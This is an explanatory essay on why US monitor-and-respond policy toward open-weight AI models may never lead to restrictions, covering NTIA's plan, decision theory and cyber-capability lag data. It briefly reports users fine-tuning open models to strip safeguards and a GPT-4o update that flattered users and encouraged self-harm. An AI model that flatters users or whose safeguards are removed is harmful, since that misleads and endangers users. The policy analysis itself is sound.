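# Why monitor-and-respond policies on open-weight AI models may never trigger

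## What is a monitor-and-respond policy on open weights?

Under a monitor-and-respond policy, a government collects evidence about open-weight AI models now and restricts them later if the evidence warrants it. The United States is the main example. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted for now, watch them for signs of danger and be ready to intervene. Critics argue that the time to intervene may never come, however closely officials watch. Defenders reply that a serious incident would force the government to act, or that monitoring is useful even if it never leads to restrictions.

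### Open weights and closed models

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model produces from an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A model is closed if its developer keeps its weights private, so that other people can use it only through the developer's app or through a programming interface (API) to which their own software sends requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes seven levels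 of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code with no conditions on use. The press often calls every downloadable model "open source", but specialists prefer "open weights" because most developers who publish weights do not publish the data and training code.

On that scale, the important boundary for policy is between using a model through someone else's service and having a copy of it. Once outsiders have copies, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, see what people do with it or keep its safeguards in place.

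*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 that show the difference. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but every existing copy would keep working, and the company could not make anyone install a corrected version.

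Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little to stop determined ones, who can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Some developers don't depend on a host at all. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

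Developers also cannot see how people use open weights on their own machines, because no data is sent back. A closed developer can check who its customers are, log their requests, look for patterns of abuse and cut off accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, put this loss of visibility first in their list of misuse risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It is a problem for a government that plans to monitor, because the models it most wants to watch are the ones whose use leaves the fewest records.

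Many of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and someone with the weights can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that any safeguard can be removed with enough data and effort, so developers can only hope to make removal more laborious. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk from frontier models among well-resourced actors.

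All this leaves a government with one effective moment for a restriction, the time before release.

### How NTIA came to recommend monitoring

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to him on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. NTIA, an agency within the department, ran the consultation, received 332 comments and published its findings on 30 July 2024.

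It compared three options in the chapter *Policy Approaches*.

The government could restrict the publication of weights for certain classes of model through a ban, export controls, licences, or a staged release in which access widens only as the developer checks for harm. NTIA accepted that restrictions could hinder would-be weapon-makers and rival states. It weighed this against the loss of outside scrutiny, slower research (including safety research), and the likely move of talent and investment to more permissive countries. If developers elsewhere kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the US did.

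At the other end, the government could leave open-weight models alone or promote them through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and help small firms and academics most. NTIA objected that it would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed or to prepare remedies.

NTIA chose the course in between, evaluating the models continuously and building the capacity to respond, mainly because it judged the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would cut off evidence, since researchers learn a great deal about models by taking them apart. Monitoring would allow time to hire staff and develop tests, and it kept the option of restricting future models. Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, described the result to the Associated Press as "a more balanced view" than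 the previous year's strong narrative about risk (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*).

The argument from evidence is reasonable, but it has a drawback that NTIA acknowledged. If researchers learn about open models mainly by studying published ones, they may be able to prove that a capability is dangerous only after someone has released a model that has it, when it is too late for a restriction to contain that model. Much of the plan is designed to avoid this problem.

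### Marginal risk

Before comparing the options, NTIA chose to count marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It set three conditions.

The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, so a dangerous answer that people can extract just as easily from a closed chatbot does not count. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models, so instructions that anyone can find with a search engine do not count either. For a decision about restricting weights, the risk must also exceed what already-published models pose, because a restriction cannot recall those.

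NTIA's purpose was to avoid placing stricter rules on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. Still, the condition about already-published models makes the baseline rise with every release. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more useful to a weapon-maker than the last. Each can show that its own contribution is small, but the world may be much more dangerous after the tenth release than before the first. Bengio and colleagues, who use much the same concept, also point out that small increases add up.

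### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that holds the plan itself, has three steps.

The government would first collect evidence by testing models, funding outside research and, where the law allowed, compelling audits. NTIA's example was the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that planned to test the safety of leading models before and after their deployment. Much of this testing would involve closed models, because open models tend to reach the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years. A closed model that can do something dangerous today is therefore an early sign of what people will be able to download later. NTIA called such signs leading indicators, and they are its answer to the problem of evidence that comes too late.

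The government then compares the evidence with thresholds. For each risk, officials would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. An important indicator is the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. A government that spots a dangerous capability in a closed model has about that long to decide whether to stop developers from releasing open models that have it.

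An appendix covers the case of AI helping an individual to make a weapon. Officials would rate how much training a person would still need with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. The two scales form a grid of sixteen cells, each listing responses that officials might consider. If somebody with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier who faces no legal restrictions, the options are restricting certain classes of model or restricting the materials. Restricting models appears in eleven of the sixteen cells, but it is the only response in just two, where the materials are already heavily regulated and the model would enable a hobbyist or an average person to make the weapon.

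Finally, the government acts. It could, for example, forbid developers to publish the weights of a certain class of model but still let the public use those models through a hosted service. It could also leave the weights alone and tighten controls on laboratory materials or improve filters against fraudulent email. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted weights, because restrictions burden the people who build with open models. It wanted officials to consider intervening only once a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

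A trigger is the finding or event that is supposed to turn monitoring into a restriction. In NTIA's plan, the trigger is an indicator reaching its threshold. A prepared instrument is a legal power, rule, threshold or testing procedure that exists before officials need it and that they can use at once. NTIA asked the government to create several such instruments but did not supply them. It presented the weapons grid as an illustration of how officials might reason and did not suggest that they adopt its thresholds.

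NTIA recommended this policy even though, it wrote, the US government did not then have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks from foundation models. A significant part of the recommendation was to build that capacity by hiring engineers, social scientists and lawyers and giving them access to models. NTIA also warned that monitoring done badly could drain public money without reducing the risks much.

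### What NTIA left undecided

NTIA did not settle who declares that a threshold has been crossed. Its weapons example assigns the choice to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario", without naming one. NTIA also left the response to discretion. The agency "may or may not decide to recommend" any of the listed responses, and elsewhere NTIA says the government "should consider intervening". By contrast, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves as if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it specified beforehand if a model crosses a given threshold. Companies may break these commitments under pressure, but an outsider can at least tell when they have.

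The legal authority for restricting open weights was also unsettled. NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act and new legislation by Congress as possible routes, but said it had not considered legal authority in detail. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

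NTIA said the length of the runway would affect how quickly policymakers had to respond. It set no deadline for any of the three steps, so officials could not use the plan to tell whether they were late.

Later work has not filled these gaps. Zhang found that the American and British governments both acknowledge restriction as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for escalating to it. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the order behind the NTIA report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A government following NTIA's plan would therefore have to work out who decides, with what power and by when, in the months before a dangerous model was published.

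## Why might watching first mean never acting?

A monitor-and-respond policy can run for years without producing a restriction, for two possible reasons. Open-weight models may never become dangerous enough to justify one, in which case the policy is working as it should. Or a model may become dangerous enough and the government may still do nothing, which is a failure. An observer would struggle to tell these outcomes apart, because both produce evaluation reports but no restrictions.

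The critics argue that if an open-weight model were dangerous, the government would probably not act in time. This argument does not depend on open-weight models being dangerous.

Governments have failed in this way before. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco and fossil fuels, where industry responded to signs of harm by calling for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that "we should take no action" on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The danger turned out to be real in these cases, but few people remember the calls for patience that turned out to be right, so the precedents show that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

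### Five links

A restriction can prevent harm only if five things go right. Officials must detect the danger, and decision-makers must accept the evidence. A legal power to restrict publication must exist, and leaders must be willing to use it. They must also use it before the developer publishes the weights or a rival publishes something equivalent.

Suppose a dangerous model is on its way, and give each link an invented chance: 80% for detection, 50% for acceptance of the evidence, 50% for the legal power, 40% for willing leaders and 60% for acting in time. The chance that all five hold is

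0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048

or 4.8%. Nobody has measured these chances, and other numbers would give another answer. The example is useful because it shows how quickly moderate odds shrink when they have to come good together. No link here is hopeless, yet the government acts in about one case out of twenty-one. If every link held nine times in ten, the chain would still hold only 59% of the time.

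In this example, making the legal power certain would help more than perfecting detection. Perfect detection would raise the overall probability from 4.8% to 6%, while certain legal power would double it to 9.6%. A monitoring programme mainly improves detection, which is already the step most likely to succeed. A legislature could settle the legal power in advance.

Multiplying chances like this is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. Leaders who have accepted that a model is dangerous are more likely to act than leaders who haven't, so an estimate of their chance of acting that ignores this is too low. The links also share causes. An attack traced to an open-weight model could both persuade sceptics and push leaders to act.

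Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of such a shock. After a shock, the chance that decision-makers accept the evidence is 95% and the chance that leaders are willing to act is 85%. Without one, the chances are 35% and 25%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but the chance that every step in the chain succeeds is now 6.4%. The chance of a restriction is 19% after a shock and 2% without one, and cases with a shock account for about three quarters of the total. If the legal power already existed, the 19% would become 39%, so preparation matters most when the government is most likely to act. The figure for acting in time is probably too high here. If the shock came from a published model, a restriction would be too late for that model and could help only with later ones.

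Critics also have to account for the government getting more than one chance to act, though those chances aren't independent. If ten dangerous models appeared one after another and the government had an independent 4.8% chance of restricting each, the chance of at least one restriction would be 39%. But if the government lacks the power to restrict the first model, it may well lack it for the second, and by the time the tenth appears, people already have copies of the other nine.

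### A threshold that moves

The chain leaves out something that may matter more than any single link. The case for restricting may weaken while officials wait.

A restriction is worthwhile only if the harm it can be expected to avert exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the government's confidence that the harm is real, *H* the harm that a restriction could still avert and *C* the cost of restricting. The condition is *p* × *H* > *C*, or

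*p* > *C* / *H*

The required confidence is therefore the loss from restricting divided by the harm it could still prevent. Both can change from one release cycle (the time between model generations) to the next.

In another invented example, restricting would initially cost 20 arbitrary units and could avert a harm of 100, so the government needs 20% confidence to act but has only 10%. In each cycle, the cost grows by 25% as more people come to rely on open models, and the harm that restricting could avert falls by 10% as copies and equivalents spread. Monitoring goes well and adds 12 percentage points of confidence per cycle.

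| Release cycle | Cost of restricting | Harm still avertable | Confidence required | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 25 | 90 | 28% | 22% |
| 2 | 31 | 81 | 39% | 34% |
| 3 | 39 | 73 | 54% | 46% |
| 4 | 49 | 66 | 74% | 58% |
| 5 | 61 | 59 | 103% | 70% |

Over five cycles, the government goes from thinking the harm unlikely to thinking it probable, but its confidence never reaches the level required to justify a restriction. It comes closest at cycle 2, about five percentage points short. At cycle 5, the required confidence passes 100%, which means a restriction would do more harm than it could prevent, even if the government were certain the harm would occur.

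Small changes to these numbers alter the result. If the cost grows by only 5% a cycle, the government needs 27% confidence at cycle 2, has 34%, and acts. If instead monitoring adds 15 points a cycle and the cost still grows by 25%, the government's confidence is just high enough at cycles 2 and 3 (40% against a required 39%, then 55% against 54%) but falls short again at cycle 4. The government then has only two cycles in which to act, and may miss them if it waits for the evidence before it starts drafting a law.

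The easiest assumption to attack is that the avertable harm falls over time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports this assumption, arguing that the case for intervening in a complex system may decline over time because action based on fuller information may come too late to work. That fits a particular capability, which a government can no longer contain once enough people have it. But each new generation of models can do more, so restricting the next release might avert more harm than restricting the last one would have. If the avertable harm grew by 10% a cycle, the government in the example would act at cycle 2 even with the cost rising by 25%.

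The example also covers only the case where the danger is real. If it were imaginary, good monitoring would usually lower confidence in it. At the start nobody knows whether the danger is real, and restricting at once would avert an expected 10 of harm at a cost of 20. The example therefore supports spending something early to slow the growth of that cost, but not restricting early.

It also makes justified inaction harder to distinguish from unjustified inaction. At every cycle in the table, the government is right not to restrict. Yet the danger was real, and a restriction at cycle 2 would have been worthwhile if costs had grown more slowly. If officials could have slowed that growth at reasonable expense, their failure was not doing so earlier.

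### Why a promise to act may not be believed

The government could try to keep the cost down by announcing that it will restrict open models if they prove dangerous. A company that believed the announcement would keep an alternative ready. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, uses the example of a flood plain to explain why such announcements tend to fail.

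The government would prefer that nobody built houses on the flood plain. If it were certain never to build dams and levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the best thing the government can do, and people know it. So they build houses there, and the army's engineers later build levees to protect them.

This is time inconsistency: the plan that is best when the government announces it stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. In the two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. If *S* is the welfare of society, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy, the best second-period policy in a plan made at the start satisfies

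∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0

The last term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour. That behaviour has already happened when the second period arrives, so an official who chooses the best policy at that point leaves the term out. Nothing makes a future official consider how expectations of the later policy affect people now. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem can arise even when the official weighs the whole future correctly.

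For open weights, x₁ is how heavily firms build on open models, and π₂ is whether the government later restricts those models. If firms expect the government to back down, they build without a fallback. Restrictions would then do more harm, so the government backs down. If firms expected it to act, they would depend less on open models, and restrictions would do little enough harm that the government could still impose them. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A threat is credible when others believe it because carrying it out will still be in the threatener's interest when the time comes. The government has no credible threat if firms have built without a fallback.

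The flood plain analogy is imperfect because nobody in the example gains from the houses being there, whereas wide use of open models brings benefits that the US government wants. Some of the dependence that makes a restriction disruptive is therefore an intended result of the policy.

Governments do sometimes solve problems of this kind. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once somebody has invented a product, letting everyone copy it is efficient, but few people would seriously propose that, because patents are part of why people invent things. For the flood plain, a law against building there would be enough.

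Such a rule need not be a ban. The St. Louis Fed's explainer *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it fixes them in advance. For example, a rule could require a developer to get a licence before publishing the weights of any model that passes a specified test. NTIA's thresholds look similar, but officials can still do nothing when a model crosses one, so a firm choosing a model to build on has to guess whether they will act.

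### The dilemma of control

Controlling a technology can become harder even if nobody thinks about future policy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and trace how Collingridge used it.

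Adoption causes both halves of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change. This is why confidence and cost rise together in the table.

Open weights shorten the early stage because easy control over any single model ends at release. After that, policymakers can control only the next generation, and by then firms and habits have already formed around the previous one.

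Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge's advice to society went beyond monitoring technology and correcting its mistakes, which is all that many people take from it. He also wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, manage entrenchment and prefer choices with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where they could not know that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less.

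By that standard, a government would watch the models, track the cost of restricting them and try to keep that cost low. NTIA did not include the last two steps in its case for monitoring. It counted the extra time as an advantage, and the drawbacks it listed were mainly public spending, burdens on companies and intrusive disclosures. It did not list a possible rise in the cost of intervening in the meantime.

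### Is waiting the cautious choice?

Supporters of monitoring can reply, with good theoretical support, that waiting has value in itself when a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming. Economists call this option value, an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is, and clearing it is permanent. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total, against 140 for clearing it at that point. If the forest does not prove valuable, keeping it is worth 60, against 140 for clearing it. At even odds, a government that committed to keeping the forest forever would get 190 on average, while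 one that waited and then chose would get 230. Clearing the forest immediately therefore has to be worth more than 230 to be justified, whereas in an ordinary comparison the threshold would be only 190.

So the act that is hard to undo has to pass a stricter test. How this applies to open weights depends on which act is hard to undo.

Option value is a reason to delay steps that are hard to reverse. Restriction may be one, because researchers and investors who move abroad may not come back, and a licensing office may outlive its purpose. Publication plainly is one, since nobody can recall the copies, so option value also supports holding back the weights until the evidence is better. A government that chooses to monitor puts off its own decision, but developers keep deciding whether to publish, and every release in the meantime is permanent.

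In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) studied a government deciding when to cut emissions of a pollutant that builds up over time. The money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours delay, but the damage may also be permanent, which favours acting sooner. In the paper's calculations, more uncertainty always meant a longer delay, because adopting the policy commits society to the whole cost while waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution.

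That supports NTIA, but the size of the effect depends on how permanent the damage is. In one of Pindyck's examples, the government should act when accumulated pollution reaches about 13 million tons if 2% of it disappears naturally each year, but at 6.7 million tons if none ever does. Published weights do not decay, though the harm they can do might. A model's skill at breaking into computers may become less valuable as defenders repair the flaws it finds, while help with making a pathogen is likely to stay dangerous for longer. Pindyck also assumed that none of the policy's cost can be recovered, which he acknowledged may be extreme.

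A restriction on publication can be easy to undo. If the government holds back one model for four months and then finds it harmless, the developer can publish it in the fifth, having lost some time. A general licensing system is harder to undo. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for short, narrow holds than for broad bans.

The OECD chapter notes that delay also gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. In a worked case on climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but that early action has the advantage if learning is slow and tipping points may come quickly.

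As Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. That assumption doesn't fully hold for model weights, because holding them back would cut off some of the evidence, as NTIA warned. This weakens the case for holding them back, though giving outside testers access before release would recover part of the lost evidence.

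The theory also assumes that whoever waits will be able to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that waiting creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a real decision to make. A government without the legal power to restrict has no credible right to act later. If the cost of restricting has outgrown the harm it could avert, as at cycle 5 in the table, there is no real decision left. In either case, the argument for waiting relies on an option that the government doesn't have.

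### Whom would withholding delay?

Holding back weights prevents harm only if it keeps the capability from people who would misuse it and could not soon get it elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up the benefits and harms to society under different release policies.

It compares four policies. The developer can keep the AI model behind its own service. It can give selected defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software, an early copy and publish later. It can also publish immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. Publishing adds a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights.

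If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the service's answers or use a foreign model. Ordinary defenders look for substitutes too, often with fewer resources. Commey gives each group a rate λ at which it finds a substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline example, adversaries wait about 1.05 years (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). Commey treats casual attackers separately because their number grows mainly through easy public access.

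A group denied the weights may still find a substitute. If it does so at an average rate of λ per year, and later years count for less at a discount rate ρ, it gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate publication would have given it. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year. The baseline adversary's share is then 73%, so withholding the weights prevents only about 27% of its access. An adversary that needed five years on average to find a substitute would lose 64% of its access, and one that needed six months would lose 15%.

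The avertable harm in the earlier example can fall because, whenever a rival publishes a comparable model, adversaries find substitutes sooner and withholding achieves less. In a simplified version of the equations, Commey shows that there can be a single threshold for how quickly adversaries find substitutes, below which withholding is better and above which publication is better. This threshold need not exist. If casual misuse is severe enough, or the irreversible loss large enough, withholding is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and if open access brings large enough benefits, publication is better even when they find them slowly.

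In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding a model then does not change what that state can do, and it may deprive defenders at home of a useful tool. Commey finds withholding justified in this case only if the casual misuse and irreversible losses it avoids outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

In the full version, each of the four policies is best under some conditions. Withholding is best when misuse is severe and adversaries find substitutes slowly. Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, withholding in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. Withholding was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most.

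These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions that Commey chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Narrower ranges cut the share for withholding to 8%, and wider ones raised it to 32%. The values are illustrative, and the user has to supply the social cost of a catastrophe. The equations also assume that a developer picks a policy and keeps to it, so they do not cover a government that waits for evidence and then changes its policy.

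Still, they weaken the case for a simple choice between publishing and withholding. A delay protects people only if somebody uses it to prepare, and with the baseline values, the best policy was to give defenders the model first and publish it about 1.7 years later. By Commey's formula, a defender then has a 72% chance of putting protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute or the public gets the model. With slower defenders, a much faster adversary and a one-year head start, the chance is 11%.

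Commey argues that a capability threshold is an incomplete trigger because two equally capable models can call for different treatment if adversaries could easily replace one but not the other. Officials would also need to know three things that nobody has measured: how long adversaries take to find a substitute, how many attackers would appear only because of public release, and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

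## Why is the evidence likely to stay ambiguous?

Officials can act on a danger only if they detect it and other decision-makers accept the evidence. Officials have far more evidence now than NTIA had in 2024, because government testers, AI companies and research groups regularly publish measurements of open-weight models. Yet informed people disagree about whether the same measurements are cause for concern. More testing would settle part of that disagreement. The rest comes from the definition of marginal risk, the lack of data on how people use released models, and the difficulty of telling an attacker's work from a defender's.

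### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose officials could score dangerous capability on a single scale and restrict any model that scored at least 10 points above the best one already public. Six developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points above the previous best. None triggers the rule, but after the sixth release, anyone can download a model 24 points above the starting level. If officials had measured every model against the starting level, the third release would have triggered the rule at 12 points.

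Such a rule depends on the size of each step, not the total. It would trigger if one developer published the whole 24-point improvement at once, but not if six developers reached the same level in smaller steps.

A moving baseline makes sense if officials ask only what each restriction could still prevent. After the fifth release, everybody already has a model at 20 points, so blocking the sixth would keep only 4 points out of reach. The mistake is to treat the releases as separate decisions, because each model officials allow raises the baseline for judging the next. A fixed baseline would instead block a seventh model that was no more capable than the sixth, with some downside and almost no benefit.

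Officials must also choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, run before it published the weights in August 2025, show how much the conclusion depends on that choice. According to Zhang, the tests covered troubleshooting in biology and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

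gpt-oss-120b added little compared with the closed model or the two Chinese ones, but it was one of a group of models that had become good enough, compared with human experts, to worry about. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and went ahead. The scores are now out of date, but choosing a baseline is still a problem. Zhang notes that marginal-risk results can mislead because they depend on agreement about what would have happened without the release, which is often hard to establish.

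### Misuse without logs

Much of the public evidence on AI in cyberattacks comes from the logs of closed-model providers. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' security analyses when they report that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations.

Tse and colleagues explain that a developer cannot attribute a particular case of misuse to its source when the model runs on a private computer, because nobody holds usage logs for it. Closed services can also put hidden markers in the text and images their models produce, but users of open weights can remove these, which makes tracing harder after an incident. Investigators sometimes find traces on the victim's side, but this depends on what the attacker leaves behind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers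 had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

The missing logs can lead the record to undercount misuse of open models. Suppose criminals misuse closed and open models 100 times each. Providers uncover 40 of the closed cases, and investigators trace 5 of the open ones. The record then shows eight times as much misuse of closed models, although the true amounts are equal. A government that waits for documented harm from open models is therefore relying on evidence that is especially hard to get.

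A quiet period is also weak evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a newly published model is causing serious misuse. If it is, they have an 80% chance of hearing nothing for several months. If it isn't, the chance is 95%, allowing for false alarms. After months of silence, they should lower their estimate only from 50% to 46%. If logs reduced the chance of missing real misuse from 80% to 20%, the same silence would lower the estimate to 17%. Critics of open weights can therefore fairly say that silence doesn't show safety, but they can't treat it as a sign of hidden harm, because it still lowers the estimate slightly.

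### How far behind are open models?

Officials can measure what a model can do without seeing any misuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test.

One evaluation used 70 short cybersecurity tasks, of which 18 suited people with technical training but little security experience and 8 called for at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

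The other kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range requires 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gave this evidence less weight because it had few ranges. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had failed to follow a long plan through.

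Overall, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, which combines results from different tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, scored 160. Among closed models, they list GPT-5.4 from March at 157, GPT-5.5 from April at 162, and Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, at 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

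AISI and Epoch measured the gap between open and closed models differently, which may be why Epoch's result, next to AISI's, suggests that open models had stopped catching up. AISI measured from the release of a closed model to the release of the open one that matched it, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was four or five months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability to show how much a model's lag can depend on whether it is measured at release or at a later date. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. A government that wants to know how long it has before a capability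 spreads needs the lag at release.

The trend also depends on the measure. AISI found a shrinking gap in cybersecurity, but estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. People who disagree about whether open models are catching up can therefore each cite a series that supports their view.

People disagree even about what a single figure means. Critics take a lag of four to seven months to mean that a capability alarming enough for a company to withhold in spring will be available to everybody by autumn. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue this in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, using a case from their employer, Anthropic. The company had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, the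 researchers found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and lacked meaningful safeguards. They concluded that it significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they granted that defenders could use it too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it gains if others accept this reading.

Supporters of open models see the same months of lag as a head start for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open equivalent. The most capable hacking model in AISI's tests has always been a closed one. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but was still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. An official could cite that assessment to argue either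 for responding or for waiting.

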